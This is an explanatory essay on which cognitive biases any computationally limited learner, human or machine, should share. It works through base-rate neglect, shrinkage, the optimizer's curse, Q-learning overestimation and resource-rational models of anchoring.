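# Which cognitive biases should any learning agent with limited computation be expected to share?

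## What would make a bias common to all limited learners?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated norm, such as the laws of probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began documenting these biases in people in the early 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now counts hundreds. Some of the best known are anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls a later estimate toward it; the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone; and framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently.

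Researchers disagree about where cognitive biases come from. Some attribute them to the limited time, memory and data that any reasoner has. If they are right, an animal, a game-playing program and a language model should share many of people's biases. Others attribute them to things that only humans have, such as a self-image to protect or ancestors who lived among predators. In that case, a machine should be free of these biases unless it picked them up from people.

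### Biased against what?

The same answer can be biased under one norm and acceptable under another, so we have to choose a norm before we can call an answer biased. *Human Rationality in Research* (Hahn, 2026) describes such norms as yardsticks that researchers developed gradually, from ancient logic to twentieth-century game theory. Research on biases relies mainly on three of them.

Coherent probability requires an agent's degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, including Bayes' rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives. Tversky and Kahneman's taxi-cab problem is a standard test. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness to a night-time accident reports a Blue cab. The witness gets colours right 80% of the time, and the task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 involve Blue cabs, and the witness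 calls 12 of those Blue. The other 85 involve Green cabs, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of those Blue. So a report of "Blue" is correct 12 times in 29, or about 41%. Several hundred people answered versions of this problem, and their most common and median answers were both 80%, the same as the witness's reliability. People who gave this answer ignored how rare Blue cabs are, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect.

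For choices the usual norm is expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the largest sum:

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a good argument for this particular sum in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions will choose as if maximising it. The preferences must rank all options without going in circles, no option may be infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third option into two gambles must leave their order unchanged.

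The remaining norm, invariance, is that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), observe that most theories of choice assume invariance without stating it, yet people violate it. In one study, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after seeing the same statistics presented as either survival rates or death rates. Of those shown survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those shown death rates. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients.

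In another of their examples, the inconsistency costs people money. Faced with two decisions at once, most people took a sure gain of $240 in one, and in the other preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options combined give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Of 150 respondents, 73% chose the worse pair. When the experimenters presented the pairs already combined, people always chose the better one.

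Scholars have long disagreed about whether every departure from a norm is an error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that many biases are sensible adaptations to the environments in which people use them, and that some of the classic findings depend on how people understood the question. As evidence for the second claim, rewording a well-known conjunction problem to ask about frequencies instead of probabilities cut the share of people committing the fallacy from 77% to 27%. Norms can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that meeting a standard of coherence can get in the way of meeting a standard of accuracy. We can still compare people with machines without settling this disagreement, by choosing a norm, giving both the same problem, and measuring the direction and size of each one's departure from the norm.

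### The best that a limited agent can do

A compute-bounded learned agent is a system that has learned from data or experience how to make judgments, and has limited time, memory or processing for each one. People, pigeons, language models, and programs that learn a game by trial and error all qualify. A pocket calculator does not, because it never learned anything. Slime moulds are a hard case, because biologists have measured how they trade speed against accuracy when foraging, but Hahn asks whether it makes sense to apply decision theory to an organism without a brain.

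Every real reasoner meets the "compute-bounded" half of the definition, because processing information physically requires energy, which is always limited. The classical norms ignore this limit, which bothered the statistician Leonard Savage, who did as much as anyone to establish them. In the 1960s, he pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, but suspected that any such theory would run into paradox.

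Computer scientists got around much of the difficulty by changing what they optimise. In the classical picture, the ideal agent is the best possible mapping from everything it has perceived to an action, whether or not any machine could compute that mapping in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game will find the right move and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

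$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it may meet, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine, averaged over those environments according to their probability. An agent that runs $l_{\text{opt}}$ is bounded-optimal. $V$ accounts for time spent thinking, since a slow program does badly when its environment changes while it runs. The standard is always attainable because a machine can hold only finitely many programs. For example, of all the programs that fit on an old computer with 8 megabytes of memory, at least one must have the best expected score in tournament chess. Optimising whole programs also avoids a regress in which the agent has to think about how long to think before each decision.

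In one simple case, the agent has several ways of reaching a decision. Method $i$ has quality $q_i$ and takes $t_i$ seconds, and each second lowers the value of the decision by $c$. The best program is the single method with the largest $q_i - c\,t_i$. Suppose a careful method has quality 0.9 and takes eight seconds, while a rough one has quality 0.7 and takes two. If $c$ is 0.01, the careful method is better, at 0.82 to 0.68. If $c$ is 0.05, the rough one is better, at 0.60 to 0.50. If the rough method tends to err in one direction and the careful one does not, the best program for this machine is biased only when $c$ is high enough to favor the rough method. This dependence on $c$ makes the idea testable.

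Resource rationality is the same idea applied to minds: making the best use of limited time and computation, with the cost of thinking counted. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, write the best rule of thumb, or heuristic, for a single judgment roughly as

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \,\in\, H_B} \big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \big)$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that brain $B$ can carry out, and the cost is whatever the same time and attention could have earned elsewhere. Nobody solves this equation in their head. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning did most of the optimising beforehand, and did it imperfectly. They think it too early to know how resource-rational people really are. One early estimate comes from Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, whose comparison with computer-derived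 heuristics put human decision-making at no more than 88% of what it could be.

When a model of this kind fails to match human data, the recommended next step is to revise the assumptions about the mind's limits and try again. That is a reasonable way to study the mind, but with enough revisions, many biases could be explained as the best use of some set of limits. A fit to human behaviour after such revisions is therefore weak evidence that a bias is general. Successfully predicting the bias in advance, in a system whose limits researchers can measure or set, is much stronger evidence.

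### Four sources of a bias

If a bias comes from limited computation, we should expect it in any learned agent with that limit, whatever the agent is made of. The agent stops early or takes a shortcut, which produces errors in a consistent direction. Anchoring is the usual candidate, on the theory that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and stop adjusting too soon.

Limited or selective experience can produce a bias even in an agent with unlimited time to think. One example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads a fair coin is more likely to land tails. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren trace it to people seeing and remembering only short sequences. Any four flips of a fair coin are as likely to come out heads-heads-heads-tails as four heads in a row. But of the 32 possible sequences of five flips, four contain heads-heads-heads-tails and only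 three contain four heads in a row, because runs of four heads can overlap within one sequence. Someone who has watched many short sequences has therefore seen the first pattern in more of them. Any learner with the same kind of data may acquire such a bias, so it can be as general as one from limited computation, but thinking more about the same data won't necessarily remove it.

Human motives and evolution would make a bias human-specific. Some psychologists explain flattering misjudgments of oneself by the need to preserve self-esteem. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, offer an evolutionary account that they call error management: when one kind of mistake was regularly costlier than the other over a species' history, selection favoured minds that lean toward the cheaper mistake. Say that fleeing from a stick costs 1, ignoring a snake costs 50, and there are nine sticks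 for every snake. Counting only those costs, an animal does best to flee whenever

$$\frac{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{snake})}{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{stick})} > \frac{9 \times 1}{1 \times 50} = 0.18$$

which means fleeing even from things that look about five times more like a stick. Snakes are a concern of animals that snakes can bite, but the arithmetic holds for anything with lopsided costs, smoke detectors included. So a machine that trains under lopsided penalties could well acquire a lean of its own.

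This evolutionary source also overlaps with the computational one. An animal with unlimited capacity would not need a distorted belief, because it could accurately believe that the thing in the grass is probably a stick and jump anyway. McKay and Efferson point out that error management explains biased beliefs, as opposed to cautious behaviour, only if we assume that the capacity for Bayesian belief is limited.

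The last source is imitation. A system that learns from what people write, or from what people approve of, can take over their biases without having any of the causes that produced them. Such a bias is an inherited bias. (A system can also have machine-specific biases, which come from its own construction and have no human counterpart.)

### Why a bias in a language model settles little

Language models are the most capable artificial learners to have faced the classic experiments, and they learn partly by imitating people. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units with an adjustable strength, or weight, on each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote.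 The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, human ratings of its answers, and graded tasks. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. The number of these tokens is a rough measure of how much the model reasons before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

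If a language model anchors, computational theories can explain this by the limited computation it has for each answer. But the model also learned from text by people who anchor, probably including textbooks that print the classic problems next to the typical human answers, and the people who rated its answers may have preferred the ones that matched their own intuitions. Each of these could explain the anchoring on its own, so observing it isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

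Experiments that vary separate parts of training can help identify where a bias comes from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that the origin of these biases is unclear and tests 32 of them. It repeats finetuning with different random seeds to see how much of the variation is due to chance, then swaps the instruction data between models with different patterns of bias. If a bias stays with the base model after the swap, it did not come from the instruction data. The base model could still have either copied the bias from people or developed it because its computation was limited, and we need to know which to decide whether the bias is general.

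Four kinds of observation would help more, though each has a hole in it.

- The bias shrinks when the agent gets more computation for the same problem. This is the most direct sign of a computational source. In language models, however, extra reasoning may also help the model to recognise a famous puzzle and recall the published solution, so the test needs fresh problems.
- The bias grows with uncertainty. An agent with vague evidence has more left to work out, so cutting its work short should do more damage. Error management also needs uncertainty to operate, as Haselton and Nettle say themselves, which makes this a poor way of telling those two sources apart.
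- The bias appears in agents that never saw human judgments. That excludes imitation outright. Animals pass this test, and studies of foraging have found several biases in them, but they share a good deal of evolutionary history with people. Artificial agents that learn from rewards or made-up data have no such history, provided that their designers did not put the bias in by hand through the choice of rewards.
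- The bias appears across unlike systems, for instance in insects, people and small neural networks trained from scratch. The systems do have to be unlike. Ten language models that learned from much the same web pages are closer to one observation than to ten.

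## Why must a limited reasoner make systematic errors at all?

Any limited reasoner will make some errors, because some problems take too long to solve exactly. We need further general arguments, about noisy evidence and about choosing between options, to explain why those errors would lean in a consistent direction instead of scattering evenly around the truth.

### Some inferences take too long

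An agent that wants its beliefs to obey the laws of probability needs a way to store how they depend on one another. One common way is a Bayesian network, which has a node for each uncertain quantity, arrows between nodes that depend on each other directly, and a table at each node giving its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. The taxi-cab problem can be represented as a network with two nodes, the colour of the cab and the report of the witness. Inference means calculating the probability of some quantities after observing others, as we did when we used the witness's report to calculate a 41% probability that the cab was Blue.

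In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that worked on every network would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that inference is this hard because a network can contain a logic puzzle. The puzzle is whether any combination of answers makes a long formula of yes-or-no variables true. With 50 variables, there are about a quadrillion combinations. In the network, a fair coin decides each variable, and other nodes work out step by step whether the formula holds. The last node has a probability above zero of being true only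 if the puzzle has a solution.

Approximating the answer doesn't help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a fixed margin of the true probability, or within a fixed factor of it. An estimate within a fixed factor of zero has to be zero, so even a rough estimate of the second kind would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. Randomized methods that are allowed to fail occasionally face nearly the same limit.

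These are worst-case results. No fast method handles every network, but a given network may still be easy. The puzzle depends on rules that hold with certainty, and *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) ties the hardness to networks that allow probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of each value changes only moderately with the values of the nodes pointing to it, the paper's algorithm finds a good approximation quickly. Small problems are easy whatever their probabilities. The taxi-cab problem takes only a few multiplications and one division, so NP-hardness can't be why people answer 80%.

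An agent can face an intractable problem without making systematic errors. Suppose it needs the probability of some event in a huge network and only has time to simulate the network once. It reports 1 if the event happened in the simulation and 0 if it didn't. Over many repetitions, the average of these reports approaches the true probability, so the method is unbiased. But each single report is nearly useless, and an agent can usually get closer to the truth by accepting some bias.

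### A biased estimate can be closer to the truth

Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts. Bias, in their narrower sense, is how far the estimates fall from the true value on average. Variance is how widely they scatter around their own average. The two add up to the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a teacher wants to estimate how far each student's ability is above or below the class average, using one test score per student. Abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test adds random noise with variance 1. If the teacher uses each score as the estimate, the bias is 0 and the mean squared error is 1.

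Now suppose the teacher halves every score. Halving cuts the variance to a quarter. But a student of true ability $\mu$ now gets an estimate of $\mu/2$ on average, which is a bias of $-\mu/2$, so the mean squared error for that student is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{4} + \frac{1}{4}$$

Since $\mu^2$ averages 1 across the class, the overall mean squared error is 1/2, half of what it was. The estimates become more accurate for most students but less accurate for those with extreme abilities, above about 1.73 or below about −1.73, who make up roughly one student in twelve. A student whose true ability is 3 receives an estimate of 1.5 on average, with a mean squared error of 2.5 instead of 1.

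Halving is also what Bayes' rule prescribes here. In general, the best estimate keeps a fraction $A/(A + \sigma^2)$ of the distance between the observation and the prior mean, where $A$ is the prior variance and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance (*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*). Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the teacher averaged four tests, the noise variance would fall to 1/4 and the best estimate would keep 80% of the score. So this bias should fade as evidence accumulates. If the noise comes from an agent's own hurried calculations, the bias should also fade as the agent spends more time on them.

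Whether the teacher's estimates count as errors depends on whether we group students by score or by true ability. Among the students who scored 2, the average ability is 1, so the teacher's estimates for them are right on average. But a psychologist who knew the true abilities would find that the teacher consistently underrates the strongest students and overrates the weakest. Experimenters usually set the true values, so like the psychologist they will record a bias even in an ideal Bayesian with noisy evidence.

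### The option that looks best is overrated

An agent can systematically overestimate the option it chooses even when its estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which is usually one that the noise pushed up. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, and about 2 with thirty. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

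The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the agent is then more likely to pick the best one, but it weakens slowly. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, the agent chooses correctly 73% of the time but still overrates its choice by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). With a gap of 2, it overrates its choice by 0.21 on average.

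Programs that learn by trial and error suffer from the same problem. In Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate $Q$ of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it revises the estimate toward a target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum selects the next action with the highest estimated value, so the target includes the same overestimate, and later updates pass it back to earlier situations.

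van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the source of the errors doesn't matter. Suppose $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates cancel out overall but have a mean square of $C > 0$. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$ that is a third, and the typical excess is larger. The errors could come from chance events in the environment, from a network too simple to fit the data, or from one so flexible that it goes astray between data points.

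They then looked at DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Although the games had no randomness, DQN overestimated the value of its own play in all six games they plotted, sometimes enormously. In the two worst cases, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Using one set of values to select the action and another to evaluate it reduced the overestimation and raised scores on several games. Some overestimation remained because the second set was only a delayed copy of the first. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of values on different batches of experience, which reduced overestimation further and beat the earlier fix on 47 of 57 games.

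I find this the clearest of the general arguments because it predicts the direction of the error in advance, and learners that had no human judgments to copy did err in that direction. However, it applies only to an agent's estimates of options that it selected because they looked good.

### Why the agent can't always correct for it

Smith and Winkler, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, recommend combining each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule, then ranking the options by the results. Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the estimates also has variance 1. The best-looking option has an average estimate of 2.18 but an average true value of 1.09. Halving every estimate removes this average overrating exactly. If the ten options are equally good, a correct prior has no spread, so the agent should ignore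 the noisy estimates entirely. This removes the 1.54 by which the best-looking option would otherwise be overrated on average.

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change which option a reasoner chooses. A reader's comment on the same article describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60, but all nine boxes contain 45 coins. Someone who takes the labels at face value chooses the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

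The Bayesian remedy depends on having the right prior. An agent that assumes the options' true values have a variance of 1, when all ten are equal, will halve its estimates and still overrate its choice by 0.77. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture notes, accepts that the remedy works but questions where the probability distributions would come from. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in a passage quoted in *The best cause will disappoint you*, argues that its estimates of what a donation achieves need adjusting toward a prior, but that an explicit calculation can rarely do this reasonably. Even an agent with a perfect prior has to combine it with the evidence, which in a large enough network is the intractable problem we began with.

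An agent that faces many similar problems can estimate the prior from the problems themselves. The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, does this by shrinking a group of estimates toward a common point by an amount that depends on how spread out they are. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* applies a version of it to 18 baseball players' batting averages over their first 45 at-bats of 1970. Shrinking these toward the group's average cut the squared error in predicting the rest of the season by 72%. But estimates for unusual cases can get worse. In a simulation with nine ordinary values and one outlier, total error fell from 10.12 to 8.13, while the error for the outlier rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

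### Accuracy can cost coherence

Shrinking toward a group average can also make estimates depend on how the data are described. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein’s Paradox*, discuss adding one more quantity to the baseball data, the share of foreign cars in Chicago. Suppose 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign. The average of all 19 numbers is about 27%, so the estimate for foreign cars shrinks to somewhat below 40%. If we had recorded domestic cars instead, the estimate would have shrunk from 60% toward roughly the same average. The two estimates then add up to less than 100%. Either way of recording the data gives a lower expected total error than no shrinkage, but the two give incompatible estimates, which violates invariance. An agent that has to improvise a prior ends up incoherent in this way, while one with a real prior about cars would not,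 because its prior for domestic cars would mirror its prior for foreign ones.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that limited agents face this kind of choice often. Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of someone buying a car who cares first about price and then about safety. A buyer who always takes the cheaper car will never contradict themselves, but they will accept a much more dangerous car to save a few dollars. A sensible refinement is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and go by safety in those cases. Now consider three cars:

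| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

With the refinement, the buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer prefers C to A. The refinement leads to better purchases even though it makes the buyer's preferences circular.

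With only two features to consider, the buyer could sensibly and coherently give each car a score that combines price and safety. But Thorstad argues that when there is a lot to weigh, weighing everything is often infeasible, so an agent has to decide case by case what to look at, and different comparisons will then use different information. Using different rules of thumb in different situations has a similar effect. Someone who picks a cereal carefully, buys it by habit for a year and then thinks again may reverse their preference even though the cereals haven't changed. Choosing afresh every week with a cruder rule would be more consistent, but could leave them with the worse cereal for good.

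Thorstad argues that pursuing coherence can make a limited reasoner less accurate, even though theorems show that, for common measures of accuracy, any incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out. For example, someone who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each has a total squared error of 0.52 whatever the weather, and moving both to 0.5 lowers it to 0.50. Thorstad replies that the theorems compare finished beliefs and leave out the work of producing them. Effort spent finding and fixing inconsistencies isn't available for gathering evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists have dropped complete consistency as a standard for people because nobody could check a large body of beliefs for it.

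I think this answer works, but it only establishes that the trade-off can happen. Thorstad claims that it happens often, not always, and supports this with examples and plausibility arguments instead of measurements. He also points out that humans seem to be both the most sophisticated animals and the least coherent, as the trade-off would predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because psychologists have spent decades searching for incoherence in humans and much less time searching for it in rats. It seems safe to draw a more modest conclusion, as Thorstad also does in *Accuracy and Coherence*, that incoherence doesn't by itself show that an agent was reasoning badly given its limits.

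### The direction usually depends on the details

Of these arguments, only the optimizer's curse lets us predict the direction of the error without further information. Shrinkage pulls estimates toward the prior mean, which depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose two teachers give the same noisy test to a student whose true ability is 0. One teacher is used to classes that average 2, and the other to classes that average −2. If each gives the test and the prior equal weight, the first will overrate the student by 1 on average and the second will underrate the student by 1, though their limits are identical. The car buyer's preferences have no overall direction either. A buyer who compares A with B and then the winner with C will choose C, while one who starts with B and C will end up with A.

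Intractability is the least informative explanation, since it implies only that any fast method will fail somewhere. To predict the direction of agents' errors, we have to specify what they do instead of the full calculation: where they start, what they look at, and when they stop.

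## Why does stopping early leave an estimate near its starting point?

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. People watched it stop, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

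Psychologists measure the size of this effect with the anchoring index, the share of the distance between a high and a low anchor that remains between the resulting estimates:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate (high anchor)} - \text{median estimate (low anchor)}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 36%. It would be 0% if the anchor had no effect and 100% if the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

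Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people adjust too little from the anchor. In their clearest example, people have a few seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. They sometimes get as far as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, which is 24, and adjust upward from there, but not far enough to reach the answer, 40,320.

This account explains the direction of the error, but not why people haven't learned to adjust more if their adjustments regularly fall short.

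### A random walk away from the anchor

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman propose in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017) that people stop adjusting early because further adjustment would take more time than it is worth. They assume that a person's knowledge implies a posterior distribution for the unknown quantity, meaning the probabilities the person should assign to its possible values given their evidence. Calculating with the whole distribution would take too long, but the person can judge how much more probable one candidate value is than another, which is enough to run the following procedure.

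1. Take the anchor as the current estimate.
2. Propose a small random change, as likely to be up as down.
3. If the new value is more probable than the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. (A value half as probable gets accepted half the time.)
4. Repeat from step 2, and report the current estimate when time is up.

Statisticians call this the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, and they use it on distributions that are too complicated to handle directly.

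Suppose someone's belief about the African percentage is a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and the wheel stops at 65. A change to 60 makes the estimate about five times more probable, so they accept it. They would accept a change to 70 only 15% of the time. The estimate therefore drifts downward, though it sometimes rises. At 35, they would accept a five-point increase 69% of the time, so the downward drift is much weaker.

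After enough steps, the walk visits each value in proportion to its probability, and the starting point no longer matters. Statisticians usually throw away the values from before then, called the "burn-in" period, because they are still biased toward the start. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman propose that people answer during burn-in. To support the idea that minds sample at all, they cite evidence that people's predictions vary as if each person had drawn a value at random from a sensible distribution.

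### When another step isn't worth it

For many distributions, the bias in this procedure falls geometrically, so each step removes roughly a fixed fraction of whatever bias is left. If the bias starts at $M$ and each step leaves a fraction $r$ of it, then $M r^i$ remains after $i$ steps. (Strictly, the theorem makes this an upper limit, and the derivation assumes that the actual bias equals it.) Time costs rise in a straight line, by $c$ per step. The best stopping point is the number of steps that minimises the sum:

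$$M r^i + c\,i$$

Suppose the anchor is 100 units from the right answer, and each step removes 10% of the remaining error but carries the same penalty as one unit of error.

| Steps | Error remaining | Error plus time cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 44.9 |
| 22 | 9.8 | 31.8 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 41.5 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 60.2 |

Each step counts as much as 1 unit of error. The first step removes 10 units and the 22nd removes about 1.1. The 23rd would remove slightly less than 1, so the agent stops with nearly 10 units of error left. Going on to 60 steps would remove almost all of that error but nearly double the sum of steps taken and error left.

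Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the general solution:

$$i^{*} = \frac{\ln\!\big(M \ln(1/r)/c\big)}{\ln(1/r)}, \qquad \text{remaining error} = \frac{c}{\ln(1/r)}$$

With the numbers above, $i^{*}$ is 22.35 and the remaining error is about 9.5 units. The table differs slightly because it uses whole steps. If the time penalty per step is ten times smaller, the agent should take 44 steps, which leaves an error of less than 1 unit. If the penalty is five times larger, it should take seven steps, which leaves an error of about 48 units. If the penalty is more than 10 per step, the agent should report the anchor. Harder problems also leave more bias. If each step removes only 5% of the error, the agent should stop after 32 steps with about 19 units remaining.

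This explains why people don't learn to adjust until their bias disappears. Doing so would leave them worse off, at least if their time has any value. In simulations by Lieder and colleagues, the best number of steps was around ten or fewer across a wide range of values placed on time, whereas textbooks advise running the same algorithm for thousands of steps.

### Why a distant anchor does more harm

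The formula for the remaining error doesn't contain $M$, the distance from the anchor to the answer. An agent that chose the best number of steps for each problem would take 44 steps from an anchor 1,000 units away, and would again end up just under 10 units short. So a distant anchor should leave no more error than a close one.

People don't behave like this. In an experiment by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker, business students added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year, then estimated the actual year of his defeat. Their average estimate rose steadily as the first year, the anchor, increased from about 500 to 1300.

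The 2017 model sets the number of steps for a whole class of problems instead of for each one. This is reasonable because an agent that knew how far its anchor was from the answer would already have solved most of the problem. For a typical distance of 100 units, the best number of steps is 22. An agent that always takes 22 steps ends up about 10% of its starting distance from the answer, so it is off by 2 units if its anchor was 20 units away and by 30 units if its anchor was 300 away.

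Bias stops rising in a straight line with the anchor once the anchor is extreme enough. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson found in 1994 that making an already absurd anchor more extreme adds less bias than making the same change to a realistic one. The model's estimate for the highest Attila anchor was also more extreme than people's answers.

### How well the model fits people

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities, including the length of the Mississippi. They set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the guesses other people made without an anchor. The average anchoring index was 48%.

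To apply their model, Lieder and his co-authors first asked 30 people online about each quantity, to find out what people believed and how sure they were. They then chose the step size and time cost that brought the model's anchoring indices as close as possible to the observed ones. In the best-fitting model, people make 29 adjustments and the average anchoring index is 53%. Across the 15 questions, the model's indices had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed ones.

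The close match between the averages is weak evidence, since a model with two adjustable numbers can usually reproduce one average. The correlation is more informative because it depends on the separately measured beliefs. In the model, anchoring is stronger on questions where people are unsure. If the person at the wheel had a standard deviation of 40 instead of 10, they would accept the wrong-way step from 65 to 70 in 89% of cases instead of 15%, and the estimate would wander near the anchor for a long time. Jacowitz and Kahneman found more anchoring on the questions where people were less confident, but almost every theory of anchoring predicts that.

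A finding by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich supports the model better. Paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring when they came up with the anchor themselves, but not when the experimenter provided it. As an example of a self-generated anchor, many Americans asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest think of 212°F and adjust down. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves, and that provided anchors affect estimates through some other process.

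Lieder and his co-authors noticed that people also knew more about the quantities in the questions with self-generated anchors. They fitted the model to those questions alone, which gave five adjustments without payment and nine with it, and then applied the same numbers to the questions with provided anchors. With self-generated anchors, the extra adjustments took the model from 66% of the way to the correct value to 78%. With provided anchors, it went 44% of the way in both cases. So one process can produce both results, because extra adjustments help little when someone hardly knows whether to adjust up or down.

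The number of steps remains a problem for the model because it is inferred from people's answers rather than measured. Across the experiments that the model fits, the number ranges from 5 to 1,000. Lieder and his co-authors point out that some of this variation arises because many small steps can have the same effect as a few large ones.

### Charging people for time and mistakes

The theory also implies that people should adjust less when delays have worse consequences, and more when mistakes do. Researchers can test this without knowing the number of steps.

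Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a task about catching buses. Participants studied ten past departure times. On each trial they saw when a commuter reached the stop and predicted when he would leave, earning up to 100 points. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second of thinking, and in some rounds they lost 10 for every unit of error. The first experiment provided no anchor, and the researchers inferred one from the pattern of answers. In the second, participants began each trial by saying whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time. After exclusions, the first experiment had 24 participants and the second had 43.

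The outcome was the relative adjustment, the share of the distance from the starting point to the actual departure time that people's predictions covered.

| | Mistakes free | Mistakes costly |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor provided, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| No anchor provided, time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Anchor provided, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Anchor provided, time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

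Both costs had the predicted effect in both experiments. This counts for more than the earlier fits because the prediction came first.

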